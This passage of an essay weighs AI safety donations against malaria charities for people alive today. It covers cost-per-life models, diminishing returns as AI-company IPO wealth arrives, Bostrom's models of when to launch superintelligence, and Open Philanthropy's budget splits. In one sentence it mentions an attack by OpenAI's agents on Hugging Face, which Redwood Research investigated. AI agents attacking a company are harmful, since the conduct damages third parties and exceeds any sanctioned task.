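When Lewis posted *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* on the Effective Altruism Forum, readers offered their own guesses. One had worked on a model in which 10,000 researchers, at £50,000 a year each, lower a 7% risk by one percentage point over ten years. The model gave a cost of about £2 per year of healthy life, though he now thought the figure should be at least 10 to 100 times higher. Another supposed that AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone within 50 years and that an extra $1 billion would remove a hundredth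 of that risk, which gives $125 per life. None of these people had measured what a dollar of research achieves, and their answers differ because they assumed different numbers for it.

Lewis's model also shows that a change in timelines and risk alone can turn AI safety from a poor buy into a better one than the malaria charity. If the risk is 10% over the next ten years instead of his 1% over a century, the annual risk is 100 times as high. Assuming $1 billion still removes a hundredth of each year's risk, the price of a year of life falls from about $4,000 to $40, less than half of what the malaria charity pays.

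### What a government would pay

The favourable comparison with health care in rich countries does not help a donor who could buy malaria nets instead. Shulman and Thornley's cautious figure of $7 million per life is about 1,400 times GiveWell's price of $5,000. The gap is smaller for protection from extinction, because the US government counts only Americans, who are about one in 25 of the people who would die. The government could pay about $23 trillion to lower the risk by one percentage point and still break even. A donor who counts everyone alive, and who could otherwise save lives at GiveWell's price, should pay no more than about $410 billion for the same reduction. A project that passes the government's test can therefore cost 56 times the most she should pay.

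Shulman and Thornley's proposals fall into that gap. If they cost the full $400 billion and lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, they save each life for about $49,000, even on the generous assumption that the catastrophe would have killed everyone. With the half-point reduction that Shulman and Thornley prefer, the cost per life is about $9,800. That is an excellent price for a government, but roughly twice what the malaria charity needs to save a life.

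The two results are compatible. A voter can support the programme because the likely alternative is some other use of American taxes, which would rarely save a life for anything close to $49,000. She can still give her own savings to malaria charities.

### What the next billion would buy

Even if $375 per life was right for the first $3 billion, a donor giving today needs to know the cost per life for the next billion. A commenter under the 2022 post thought that the first $1 billion spent on existential risk would do a great deal of good, but expected at least tens of billions to follow over the next few decades. Additional donations would then do perhaps 10 to 100 times less good than the first billion. If saving a life costs $375 at the start, it would later cost between $3,750 and $37,500. The lower figure is still slightly below the malaria charity's cost per life, but the higher one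 is 7.5 times that cost.

The same commenter gave an example with larger sums. Lowering existential risk by one percentage point might cost $10 billion, which would save lives about 20 times more cheaply than GiveWell's charities. Lowering it by a second point might cost over $100 billion, which would remove almost all of that advantage. He concluded that existential risk might be a top cause on present lives alone, but that a donor would need to give at least moderate weight to future people to be confident that it is.

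The contributor doubted that early money goes furthest, replying that AI safety was too immature to offer the first funders many easy gains, and that it was unclear whether past work had helped on balance, apart from bringing people into the field. Another commenter expected roughly *logarithmic* returns, meaning that each doubling of total spending buys the same reduction in risk. The value of the next dollar is then inversely proportional to what the field has already spent, so it is a tenth as great at $10 billion as at $1 billion, and a hundredth as great at $100 billion, which matches the range of 10 to 100.

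Until recently, the field was probably close to the favourable end of that range. At its 2025 rate of $157 million a year, Coefficient Giving would have needed more than six years to spend $1 billion on technical AI safety. But far more money may be coming. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. At that price, its seven co-founders' promise to give away 80% of their shares is worth $112 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. In March, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the same promise at $37.8 billion.

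*How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the company has also promised 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, and that the non-profit foundation that controls OpenAI owns 26% of it. Berger expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, a projection that depended on both companies going public (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*).

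Nobody knows how much of this money will reach AI safety. Anthropic intends to keep much of its safety research in-house and has mentioned the effects of AI on jobs as one use for the fund. Some of its employees may prefer to support hen welfare or spend the money on themselves. Coefficient Giving has promised some of the future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments to malaria nets (Against Malaria Foundation, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026).

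As more money goes to global health, saving a life there will become more expensive too. The marginal cost of saving a child from disease or hunger may rise from about $5,000 to $15,000 or more in the coming years, according to *Tehnološka podjetja napovedujejo največji val vlaganj v dobrodelnost*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*. Berger regards this as good news, because donors would already have paid for the cheapest ways to save lives. The higher cost would also make AI safety easier to justify, because the risk reduction that $1 billion must buy to break even would shrink from one in 41,000 to one in 123,000.

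The two effects pull in opposite directions:

| Returns to AI safety | Cost per life | Compared with a $5,000 charity | Compared with a $15,000 charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the 2022 post estimated | $375 | 13 times cheaper | 40 times cheaper |
| 10 times lower | $3,750 | 1.3 times cheaper | 4 times cheaper |
| 100 times lower | $37,500 | 7.5 times dearer | 2.5 times dearer |

If returns are logarithmic, we can estimate when AI safety would lose its lead. Suppose that saving a life through AI safety costs $375 once the field has spent $1 billion in total. AI safety would then stop beating the $5,000 charity when total spending reaches about $13 billion, and the $15,000 charity at about $40 billion. If a tenth of the new philanthropy Berger projects went to AI safety, the field would reach $13 billion in about three years and $40 billion in about ten. But if the starting cost is $3,750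 per life, AI safety would lose its lead over both charities within the first year.

Funders may struggle to spend the money that fast. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on the software company Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. To spend $4 billion a year, a tenth of the projected total, funders would have to make about 110 grants of that size each year. Kumar Garg, whose organisation matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". If good projects run out, extra donations will go unspent or fund weaker projects, and the price per life could rise faster than the logarithmic rule implies.

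A donor who expects this can respond by giving early. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pandemics, argued before the company went public that if a great deal of money will soon reach the charities he supports, his own dollars are worth more to them now. The donor could also look for groups that may receive little of the new money. Transformer expects little of it to reach organisations such as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of more powerful AI, because donors from the industry may not want to fund its critics. If these groups' work is effective, an extra dollar might continue to do a lot of good there for much longer.

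### Whether short timelines make a dollar go further

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Forethought researchers who study how society might handle the arrival of advanced AI, challenges the assumption that money spent on AI safety does more good if AI is coming soon. The reasoning behind that assumption is that the danger would be closer and fewer people would have had time to work on it. The paper separates how likely a timeline is from its *leverage*, meaning how much someone can achieve if that timeline is correct. It compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automatic by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

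In the 2027 world, they think the risk of AI taking control is higher, because progress is likely to be faster and institutions have less time to react. There is therefore more risk to reduce. But a funder has little time to start organisations or train researchers, and would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully. In the 2035 world, the funder would have eight more years to do these things. The effective altruism community has historically grown by 10–25% a year, and if that continued, its resources would be two to six times as large by then. Funders might also be able to pay for large numbers of AI systems that do research and remain under human control, which would be much easier to scale up than hiring humans. But governments and other donors would probably be doing more about the problem, leaving fewer good opportunities.

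Forethought concludes that people who already know the field and can start work immediately should probably focus on short timelines, while funders should focus on timelines closer to 2035. It calls the work a rough research note and is not very confident in the conclusion.

Part of their reasoning is also irrelevant to a donor who cares only about present people. They estimate that, if humanity avoids an AI takeover, the long-term future will be 30–50% more valuable in the 2035 world than in the 2027 world, so for them work on the 2027 world must achieve 30–50% more risk reduction to be equally good. The donor's own adjustment is much smaller and favors the 2027 world, because about 99% of people alive now would still be living at the end of 2027 and about 93% at the end of 2035. For her, work on the 2035 world needs to achieve only about 6% more risk reduction to be equally good.

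That makes the 2027 world more attractive to her than it is to Forethought, but she still has to spend the money usefully. If most of the new Anthropic wealth becomes available only in spring 2027, donors will have well under a year to do any good with it in that world. Stan makes the related point that funding for independent scrutiny of AI now depends on the value of AI companies. If AI advances quickly, those companies will probably be worth a great deal, and safety groups may have more money than they can use. If it stalls, much of the money may disappear. So an extra dollar from someone outside the industry could do the most good if AI takes longer than investors now hope.

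Lewis's model looked so favourable because it assumed that $1 billion removes the same fraction of the risk on any timeline. That assumption is doubtful for large sums. It is more plausible for a researcher who can start immediately or a small grant to a group that is short of cash, so a donor with $1 million is in a better position here than one with $10 billion.

### An agreement that may not last

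Commenting on *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, MacAskill doubted that near-termists and longtermists really agree about what to do. Even if they do, he called the agreement "very fragile", because it could end as more money and attention went to existential risk or as the evidence changed. He preferred to promote the goal that he actually had, so that his allies would adjust their methods when circumstances changed. When campaigners tell people to eat less meat for their health, some of them switch from beef to chicken, which is worse for animals because it takes many more chickens to provide the same amount of meat. Similarly, if people join the AI safety movement only because they fear dying soon, and AI progress then slows for ten years, they may leave for something unrelated instead of moving to the next most important problem for the long term. (He also worried that some would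 decide to speed AI up.)

Nanda replied that anyone who works on AI risk has to accept the arguments about AI anyway, so persuading them of longtermism first just adds a step. He thought very few people accept that AI is likely to kill them and then rationally choose another cause because future generations don't matter to them. He also wanted people who reject longtermism to feel welcome in the field. And if transformative AI is less than 20 years away, he was not sure that slowly spreading concern for the far future would achieve much before it arrived.

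Nanda is probably right about recruits. People choosing a career rarely compare the cost of saving a life in two fields, and a convincing argument that AI may kill them is likely to be enough to recruit them. MacAskill's point is stronger for large donors, who do make that comparison. Other commenters described grants on which near-termists and longtermists already disagree. A near-termist has little reason to fund refuges for a few survivors and does not need the risk to stay low forever, whereas a longtermist wants protection that lasts for centuries.

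Diminishing returns could produce the same split over AI safety itself. On the logarithmic assumptions above, a near-termist should return to malaria nets when the field has spent about $13 billion, while a longtermist should keep funding AI safety for far longer. The near-termist would keep funding it too if she cared enough about the future, and how much is enough depends on the cost of saving a life. If AI safety comes to cost $37,500 for each present life saved, she would have to think extinction 7.5 times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive for AI safety to match a charity that saves a life for $5,000. If the charity's cost per life had risen to $15,000 by then, 2.5 times as bad would be enough.

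## The view that present people have reason to want advanced AI sooner

About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and advanced AI that went well might save many of them. So far the donor has considered only the people AI might kill. If she counts only people now alive, she has to count those it might save too, and this gives her a reason to want AI sooner.

In a 2022 comment under *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, MacAskill worried about campaigners telling people who don't care about future generations how important AI is. Those people might notice how good AI could be for themselves ("a digital immortality of bliss!"), decide that the risk was small by comparison, and become *accelerationists*, who want developers to build AI faster. He added that this view was already common in Silicon Valley.

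MacAskill presented this conclusion as a way a recruitment pitch could go wrong, but it might be correct for someone who thinks only present people matter. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) worked out the conditions under which it would be correct. In his earlier papers on existential risk, he had mostly argued from the interests of future generations.

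### An operation for a fatal condition

*Superintelligence* usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities in almost every field, though Bostrom declines to define it precisely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on developing it, called their book on the subject *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that everyone now alive will also die if nobody builds it. Other writers have compared building it to Russian roulette, but Bostrom prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who can have a dangerous operation now, wait for a better surgeon, or refuse surgery and die of the disease.

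His first model offers only two options, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07% a year. Someone who faced that risk every year would live for another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy when:

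**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

Present people have reason to want advanced AI sooner at any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

Launching at a 90% risk is better than never launching, but that doesn't make the risk acceptable, because people could also launch ten years later at a much lower risk. It is more useful to ask how long to wait.

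### How long to wait

Bostrom's second model gives everyone a constant risk of death of about one in 40 per year before the launch and one in 1,400 after a successful one. Meanwhile, safety research removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year. Waiting is worthwhile until the next year's fall in risk no longer makes up for the people who would die during that year. These are some of the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, for different risks at the start:

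| Share of the risk removed each year | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait for advanced AI makes sense only when the risk is high and safety research reduces it slowly but steadily. If the research achieves nothing, there is no point in waiting for it, and if it works very quickly, the wait can be short.

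However, the model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes that one in 40 people dies each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths next year. At the current rate of 170,000 a day, there would be 62 million. Bostrom chose his rate because it gives the right average lifespan, but most people die when they are old, so far fewer of the people alive today will die in the next decade than his model implies. This changes some of the results substantially. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. If 92% of people now alive will survive the next ten years, as population projections suggest, the best delay is about ten years instead of eight months.

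*Discounting*, or giving less weight to years further in the future, also favours caution. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years today, and 40 are worth about 18. The highest risk at which launching now beats never launching then falls from 97% to 44%. If life after the launch is twice as good, that limit rises to 72%. Someone who discounts the future cares less about living for centuries but is also more eager for the better life to start soon.

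### Hurrying first and pausing later

Nobody can launch superintelligence today, so Bostrom's fuller model separates the years until the technology exists from a deliberate pause before developers deploy it. He expects safety research to go much faster once researchers can study the actual system, test it under controlled conditions and use its help.

In one scenario the technology is five years away, and research removes 5% of the risk each year until then. Once the system exists, research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for 3.6 months and 25% a year for the following year, before slowing to 5% and eventually 2%. A pause at that point therefore removes about 30% of the remaining risk in its first 3.6 months and nearly half in its first 1.3 years. The best pause is about nine months if the risk is 20% at the start of the five years, and 1.3 years if it is 50%.

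Bostrom then lets the decision-maker shorten the five years as well. Whether the starting risk is 20% or 50%, the best plan is to get the technology immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

A simpler calculation, which uses actual death rates and counts only how many present people survive, supports just part of this. At a starting risk of 20%, skipping the five-year wait means roughly 100 million more people survive, because the extra research would save fewer people than would die during the wait. At 50%, skipping the wait means over 200 million fewer people survive. Bostrom gets a different answer at 50% because his model has a higher death rate, discounts the future and assumes life after the launch is twice as good.

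The plan also depends on someone being able to pause. A company ahead of its rivals can stop until they catch up, but Bostrom puts the current lead at a few months at most, much less than 1.3 years. He suggests the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle. If developers hurry and then find they can't pause, they launch at a 50% risk instead of about 26%.

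### What a year's delay costs

Suppose developers could launch advanced AI today with a 20% chance of killing everyone, or spend a year on safety first. During that year, about 62 million of the 8.2 billion people now alive would die. A successful launch might have saved them, but there was a 20% chance it would have killed them anyway, so the expected loss from the delay is about 50 million lives.

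Some 8.14 billion people would still be alive at the end of the year. Lowering the risk by one percentage point would save about 81 million of them, so a fall of 0.61 points is enough to break even. In general, the delay breaks even when:

**Deaths during the delay × (1 − risk today) = fall in risk × people alive after the delay**

| Risk if developers launch today | Break-even fall, in percentage points | Share of the risk that the year must remove |
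|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.75 | 75% |
| 5% | 0.72 | 14% |
| 20% | 0.61 | 3% |
| 50% | 0.38 | 0.8% |

Someone who thinks the risk is 20% should therefore support a year's delay if she expects it to remove even a twentieth of that risk. If the risk is 1%, which is Nanda's threshold, safety researchers would have to remove three-quarters of it to justify that delay, which seems unlikely. People who agree that AI is dangerous enough to work on can still disagree about whether to slow it down.

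These figures make a very generous assumption about AI medicine, namely that it would have saved all 62 million people, including those who die in accidents and wars. If it would have saved only half of them, the break-even fall halves. If it would have saved nobody, the delay costs no lives at all. (It matters less how quickly the cures arrive. If they take ten years to develop after the launch, a year's delay still means that they arrive a year later.)

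### Whether present people are all that matters

Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk. In the comments, Oliver Habryka objected that a view that ignores future generations is no basis for a decision about human extinction. He compared it to the view of someone who would kill any number of people to avoid dying. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned like this, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. He also thought the choice of moral view had settled the answer before Bostrom did any modelling.

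Bostrom had already told another commenter, Jan Kulveit, that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks its implications are worth working out because it may be one part of a more plausible view, or one faction in a "moral parliament" where several moral theories have votes. In reply to Habryka, he argued that governments use an even narrower standard in practice, since they care relatively little about foreigners who are already alive. Habryka answered that almost any politician would still be horrified if everyone in the world became infertile, even if everyone alive went on to live a happy life.

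Habryka has given good reasons to reject the donor's starting point, but the donor can't rely on them if she wants to keep it. She can't leave out future generations when that makes AI safety look like a near-term cause, then count them when leaving them out favours developing advanced AI sooner.

Kulveit's objection is harder for a donor to dismiss. People alive today want their children to be happy and the world not to end, as well as long and pleasant lives for themselves. She can respect those wishes without giving any weight to people who don't exist yet. If she decides that extinction would be twice as bad for present people as their deaths alone, then at 20% risk, a year's delay has to lower the risk by only about 0.3 percentage points to break even, rather than 0.61.

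Bostrom agrees that people have such wishes. He thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because some people would wait for their grandchildren's sake and others would hurry for their parents'. He leaves to future work the wish that the world should not end, although it could change his results considerably. One commenter doubted that this wish is strong, citing falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which respondents did not rate extinction as uniquely bad when asked a simple question about it.

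Present people's interests also differ. Those who are old or sick gain most from getting advanced AI sooner, while a healthy child has more time to wait. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, partly because poor people can expect to die sooner on average, even though poor countries have younger populations. But malaria nets mostly save small children, who could then wait several decades for safer AI.

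### Uncertain cures and extra centuries

No one has shown that superintelligence would stop people from ageing. Bostrom's main answer is that even if it added only 20 years to the average life, that gain would justify a 33% risk if the alternative were never to launch. But under the same assumption, people lose much less by waiting. Measured in years of life, a one-year delay to a launch that carries a 20% risk breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.2 percentage points.

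The donor might instead think there is a one-in-ten chance of 1,400-year lives and otherwise no change in lifespan. Launching now would still be better than never launching at any risk up to 77%. To break even, a year's delay would have to lower the risk by only 0.06 percentage points if she counts lives, but by about 0.5 points if she counts years, because the small chance of very long lives outweighs almost everything else. Many near-termists reject longtermism because they distrust arguments that multiply small chances by huge numbers, and they should be equally wary of this argument.

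People also may not value extra centuries in proportion to their length. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. He therefore tries a formula from health economics in which each additional year is worth a little less than the one before. In one version of the model, where the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the formula lengthens the best wait from 6.7 years to 8.4.

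The adjustment is mild, however. Under that formula, without discounting, a person who refused the coin toss would still accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining years. Many people would refuse that too, and nobody has ever actually had to choose between living for decades and living for centuries.

A more extreme view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", is that living past about 70 adds little to a life. He accepts that this view would justify waiting significantly longer. But he thinks people who hold it are confusing old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but we can infer little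 from it about how much anyone would value living past 800.

### What this means for donors

All of this is an argument against delaying AI. It gives a donor no reason to oppose safety work that doesn't slow AI down. If anything it makes that work more valuable, as Nesov argued: if people could live for 1,400 years, preventing a catastrophe would save about 32 times as many years of life per person as it would with ordinary lifespans. (A child whom a net saves from malaria might live to benefit as well.)

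Faster safety research also shortens the wait. In the version of Bostrom's model where extra years are worth progressively less, if the risk starts at 50% and research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best plan is to wait 8.4 years and launch at a risk of 21%. If research removes 50% a year, the best wait falls to 3.6 years and the risk at launch to 4%. People who want AI soon and people who fear it should therefore both want to fund faster safety research, although its cost is unknown.

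Better tests can help too. In another version of the model, developers don't know how dangerous their system is and learn from repeated safety tests. The tests lead them to launch earlier on average in some scenarios and later in others, but present people are better off in every case. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if developers are prepared to act on the results.

A donor still has reason to check whether a safety project slows AI down, because on this count even a short delay could cancel the project's benefit. A $1 billion project that only just matches a malaria charity saves 200,000 lives, about as many as are lost worldwide in 28 hours. If AI would have gone well and cured everyone, delaying it by little more than a day would cancel out that benefit. For a project that lowered the risk by 0.01 percentage points, a delay of about five days would do the same.

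A campaign for a pause has to pass a stricter test, since delay is its purpose. If the donor thinks the risk is 20%, the campaign must aim for a pause that would lower the risk by more than 0.61 percentage points per year, and must have a reasonable chance of securing that pause. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways such efforts could backfire. A pause might come too early and discredit later ones, push the work into military programmes or less cautious countries, or turn into a permanent ban. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

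If ordinary medical research, or AI much weaker than superintelligence, greatly slowed ageing, people alive today would lose less by waiting for safer AI, so a much longer wait could be worthwhile. In Bostrom's example, a treatment cuts the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence, since most people now alive could still expect to be alive then.

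## The charge that Open Philanthropy's beliefs and budgets conflict

Open Philanthropy's leaders have written that AI could transform the world within decades and might end in catastrophe, yet the organisation has given more to global health than to AI safety. Several critics think this is inconsistent. Their complaint, put together from what different people have written, goes like this:

1. The organisation's leaders think transformative AI is likely to arrive within decades.
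2. They think it could kill everyone or permanently disempower humanity.
3. They have a near-termist budget whose purpose is to help people alive today as much as possible per dollar.
4. AI safety may help those people more per dollar than grants for global health do.
5. The near-termist budget should therefore pay for AI safety, or the organisation should stop dividing its money in this way.

Open Philanthropy's leaders and staff have put their beliefs about timelines and danger in writing, and they describe the health budget's purpose roughly as critics do. But the claim that AI safety may save the lives of people alive today more cheaply comes from the critics. Muehlhauser doubted that claim when it came up on Twitter in 2022.

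### What the leaders expected, and when

In *The "most important century" blog post series* (2021), Holden Karnofsky argued that this century could be the most important ever for humanity. Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy at the time. He thought advanced AI could speed up science and technology enough to bring about a deeply unfamiliar future far sooner than most people imagine. He told 80,000 Hours that he wrote the series partly because his organisation was making "really big decisions based on this strong belief".

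One post in the series, Karnofsky's *AI Timelines*, gives his probabilities for transformative AI alongside some of the forecasts behind them:

| Basis of the forecast | By 2036 | Around mid-century | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's own conclusion | over 10% | about 50% by 2060 | about two-thirds |
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% by 2060 | about 70% |
| Cotra's biological anchors report | over 10% | about 50% by 2055 | about 80% |
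| Past effort and investment only | 8% | 13% by 2060 | 20% |

Cotra's 2020 report starts with the size of the human brain. It estimates what it would cost to train an AI model that big to do the hardest tasks people do, based on the usual patterns in training costs, and then when that would become cheap enough for someone to try. In August 2022, while still at Open Philanthropy, Cotra moved her own median date from about 2052 to about 2040.

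The forecast in the bottom row is based only on how long people have been trying to build transformative AI, the researchers and computing power they have used, and the fact that they haven't succeeded yet. It gives an 8% chance by 2036, even though it leaves out everything that AI systems can already do. The survey is a less exact match for the other rows, because its question was about human-level machine intelligence, and researchers who got a slightly different question gave much later dates.

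Karnofsky acknowledged that his own organisation had produced many of the reports he relied on, and that no expert consensus supported his conclusion. Outside experts had reviewed most of the reports, with some significant disagreements. But he thought waiting for a consensus would be a mistake, because no established field studies the question and every extra year of preparation is valuable. He also agreed with people who had told him, when he worked at GiveWell, that demanding randomised trials for everything could rule out some of the best ways to do good. Critics can quote this against anyone who would keep AI safety out of the near-termist budget just because no trial can test it.

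About half of the people alive when these forecasts were made will still be living 50 years later. If we spread Karnofsky's remaining probability evenly between 2060 and 2100, he gave transformative AI about a 55% chance of arriving within those 50 years. That is easily enough to justify concern for present people, but he also left a 45% chance that transformative AI would arrive too late to affect most of them, or never arrive.

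The organisation's leaders did not all agree either. Berger spent most of his time there on global health and wellbeing, eventually overseeing all of its grants in that area. In Coefficient Giving's letter for 2025, he recalls being glad that colleagues worked on AI risk but doubting that the work was as important or tractable as they thought. For several years he half expected AI progress to slow down. By March 2026, when he published the letter, he increasingly saw continued fast progress as "the default path rather than an aberration".

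The charge is weaker as applied to 2021, when two leaders who disagreed about AI could reasonably run two budgets, each following his own judgement. That explanation is less convincing in 2026, when a single chief executive oversees both budgets and takes short timelines seriously.

### How dangerous they think it is

The funder's official language about the danger is cautious. In a request for proposals on AI governance, Coefficient Giving calls it "plausible" that rapid progress could lead to extreme risks, including human extinction or permanent disempowerment by misaligned AI. "Plausible" could mean a 1% chance or a 30% chance. Carlsmith, who worked there until 2025, was more specific. AISafetyIsNotLongtermist used the 7.9% from Carlsmith's report to estimate his own chance of dying.

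Both the request for proposals and Carlsmith's figure combine extinction with futures where people lose control but may survive, and a donor counting present lives has to separate the two. If half of the probability is for futures where nobody dies, and safety work reduces both kinds of outcome equally, each life saved costs twice as much as it would if all of the probability were for extinction. The critics' second premise is therefore easier to document than the narrower claim they need, that AI could kill people now alive.

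Claire Zabel came closest among Open Philanthropy's staff to making the critics' argument. She led the team that funded the growth of the longtermist part of the effective altruism community. Zabel (2023), in *EA and Longtermism*, wrote that helping humanity through the arrival of transformative technologies was "likely the most important thing anyone can do these days". She no longer considered either effective altruism or longtermism a *crux*, meaning a belief that would change her conclusion if she gave it up. She wrote the post as a memo in July 2022 and published it in June 2023, making clear that it was not an official position.

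Zabel wanted recruiters to experiment with a simpler message, that "you and your loved ones might literally die" because a few people are being reckless with technology, and that it would be good to stop them. She thought this message would have been much less persuasive ten years earlier, when existential risks seemed less likely to arise soon. Since then AI had improved greatly, more credible people had warned about it, and respected institutions had handled COVID-19 badly. She admitted that surprisingly many of the people doing valuable work on existential risk had come to it through effective altruism, and that she knew of relatively few who had come because of the danger alone.

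Zabel's post supports the critics less than it might seem to, because it is about recruiting people and does not discuss what an extra dollar achieves in AI safety or malaria prevention. Someone can think AI is the most important thing to work on and still believe the field needs good researchers more than money. Zabel also favoured more separation between causes. She had heard that some people in global health and animal welfare felt the focus on existential risk was damaging their reputations and crowding them out, and she thought separate brands might help.

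Barnes (2023) noted in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes* that by November 2023 Open Philanthropy had renamed its longtermist community team "GCR Capacity Building", where GCR stands for global catastrophic risks. Barnes mildly opposed the wider shift in language. He thought it might attract more resources, but at the expense of longtermist work unrelated to catastrophes.

The new name also makes the charge a little harder to answer. Different values can justify separate budgets for longtermists and near-termists, but near-termists also want to prevent catastrophes, so a separate budget for that needs another justification. The values still matter, though. A commenter under *Should we spend a lot of time talking about longtermist philosophy?* reported the view of Max Nadeau, who has worked on the funder's AI safety grants. Nadeau thought that people clearly don't need longtermism to support work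 on catastrophic risks, but that it clearly affects how Open Philanthropy ranks its priorities.

### Where the money went up to 2025

Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, an increase of more than 50%, so its total for 2024 was probably around $670 million. That makes it possible to estimate some shares:

| Period | Category | Amount | Approximate share of all giving |
|---|---|---|---|
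| 2017 onwards | AI safety | $336 million | 12% |
| 2024 | Technical AI safety | $46 million | 7% |
| 2024 | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | 25% |
| 2025 | Technical AI safety | $157 million | 15% |
| 2025 | Global health and wellbeing | over $400 million | 40% |

The share that went to AI in 2024 could be 7% or 25%, depending on which AI work is counted. The 25% figure comes from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* and includes *fieldbuilding* (paying to train people and start organisations). A critic who quotes only the 7% for technical safety makes the organisation look far less interested in AI than it is. The 15% for 2025 also understates AI spending, since the remaining $450 million or so included other AI work as well as biosecurity.

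The total since 2017 is the least reliable figure. It comes from Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, which takes it from an analysis posted on LessWrong and dates it to 2017–2024. If this total and the $168 million are both right and cover the same kinds of grant, half the spending over those eight years happened in 2024. More likely, the total stops earlier or leaves out some of the fieldbuilding. AI totals can also include money that few people would now call safety funding, such as the $30 million that Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation gave to OpenAI's non-profit in 2017.

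The couple's giving to health charities is easier to document. According to Forbes India, by late 2025 they had given $308 million to the Malaria Consortium, $206 million to Evidence Action for deworming, clean water and other programmes, and $103 million to Helen Keller Intl. These gifts total $617 million, nearly twice the estimated total for AI safety.

However, "global health and wellbeing" covers much more than health. Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) describes campaigns for broiler chickens in France and Germany, housing reform in California and Washington State, research on tuberculosis and malaria, air pollution monitors, and lobbying for foreign aid. The $400 million is for people and farm animals together. If AI safety did deserve near-termist money, the money wouldn't have to come from the malaria programmes.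 The organisation could take it from whichever of these grants did the least good.

Open Philanthropy chooses its health grants more or less to help present people as much as possible per dollar. Forbes India reports that staff often estimate how many years of healthy life a grant will save. To qualify, a grant must do as much good per dollar as giving $2,000 to an American who earns $50,000 a year. Tuna calls the choice of cause "the most important decision a philanthropist makes". Otis Reid, who runs the health and wellbeing work, says that even a mediocre malaria charity in Africa will save more lives than the best charity working on a very obscure disease in America.

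The critics' argument has the same form as Reid's. If choosing the right cause matters more than choosing the best charity within it, a funder who wants to save lives should at least ask whether AI safety is a better cause than malaria.

### How the critics put it

Alexander remarked that effective altruists weren't following near-termist ideas "to their logical conclusion." This can be read as an accusation, but he also doubted that any real decision depended on the 2022 post's prices for each cause. The post's author replied that the post wasn't meant to change what large funders do, and thought those funders were already fairly convinced of longtermism, diversified somewhat across worldviews, and were short of good projects to fund.

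Other critics think AI risk should never have been called longtermist. In 2022 the journalist Matt Yglesias found the label puzzling, since the people who used it were warning about large risks over short periods. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was also somewhat confused that longtermists seemed to expect the danger "in the very short term". *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* argues that people can consider at least some existential risks a top priority without accepting longtermism.

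Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, answered Altman that the label affects how risks compare. He supposed that a nuclear war might kill one or two billion people at worst, while extinction would kill eight billion. Someone counting only those deaths would think extinction four to eight times as bad. A longtermist would think extinction vastly worse, because humanity could recover from the war. So longtermism can still change how a funder divides money between AI and nuclear war, even if both threaten people alive today.

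Moving AI safety from a longtermist budget to a near-termist one would change what it competes with for money. In a longtermist budget it competes with biosecurity and other ways of protecting the future, while in a near-termist budget it would compete with malaria nets. The move would not by itself increase any researcher's funding, so people who think AI is in the wrong category still have to show that AI safety is a better use of near-termist money than the alternatives.

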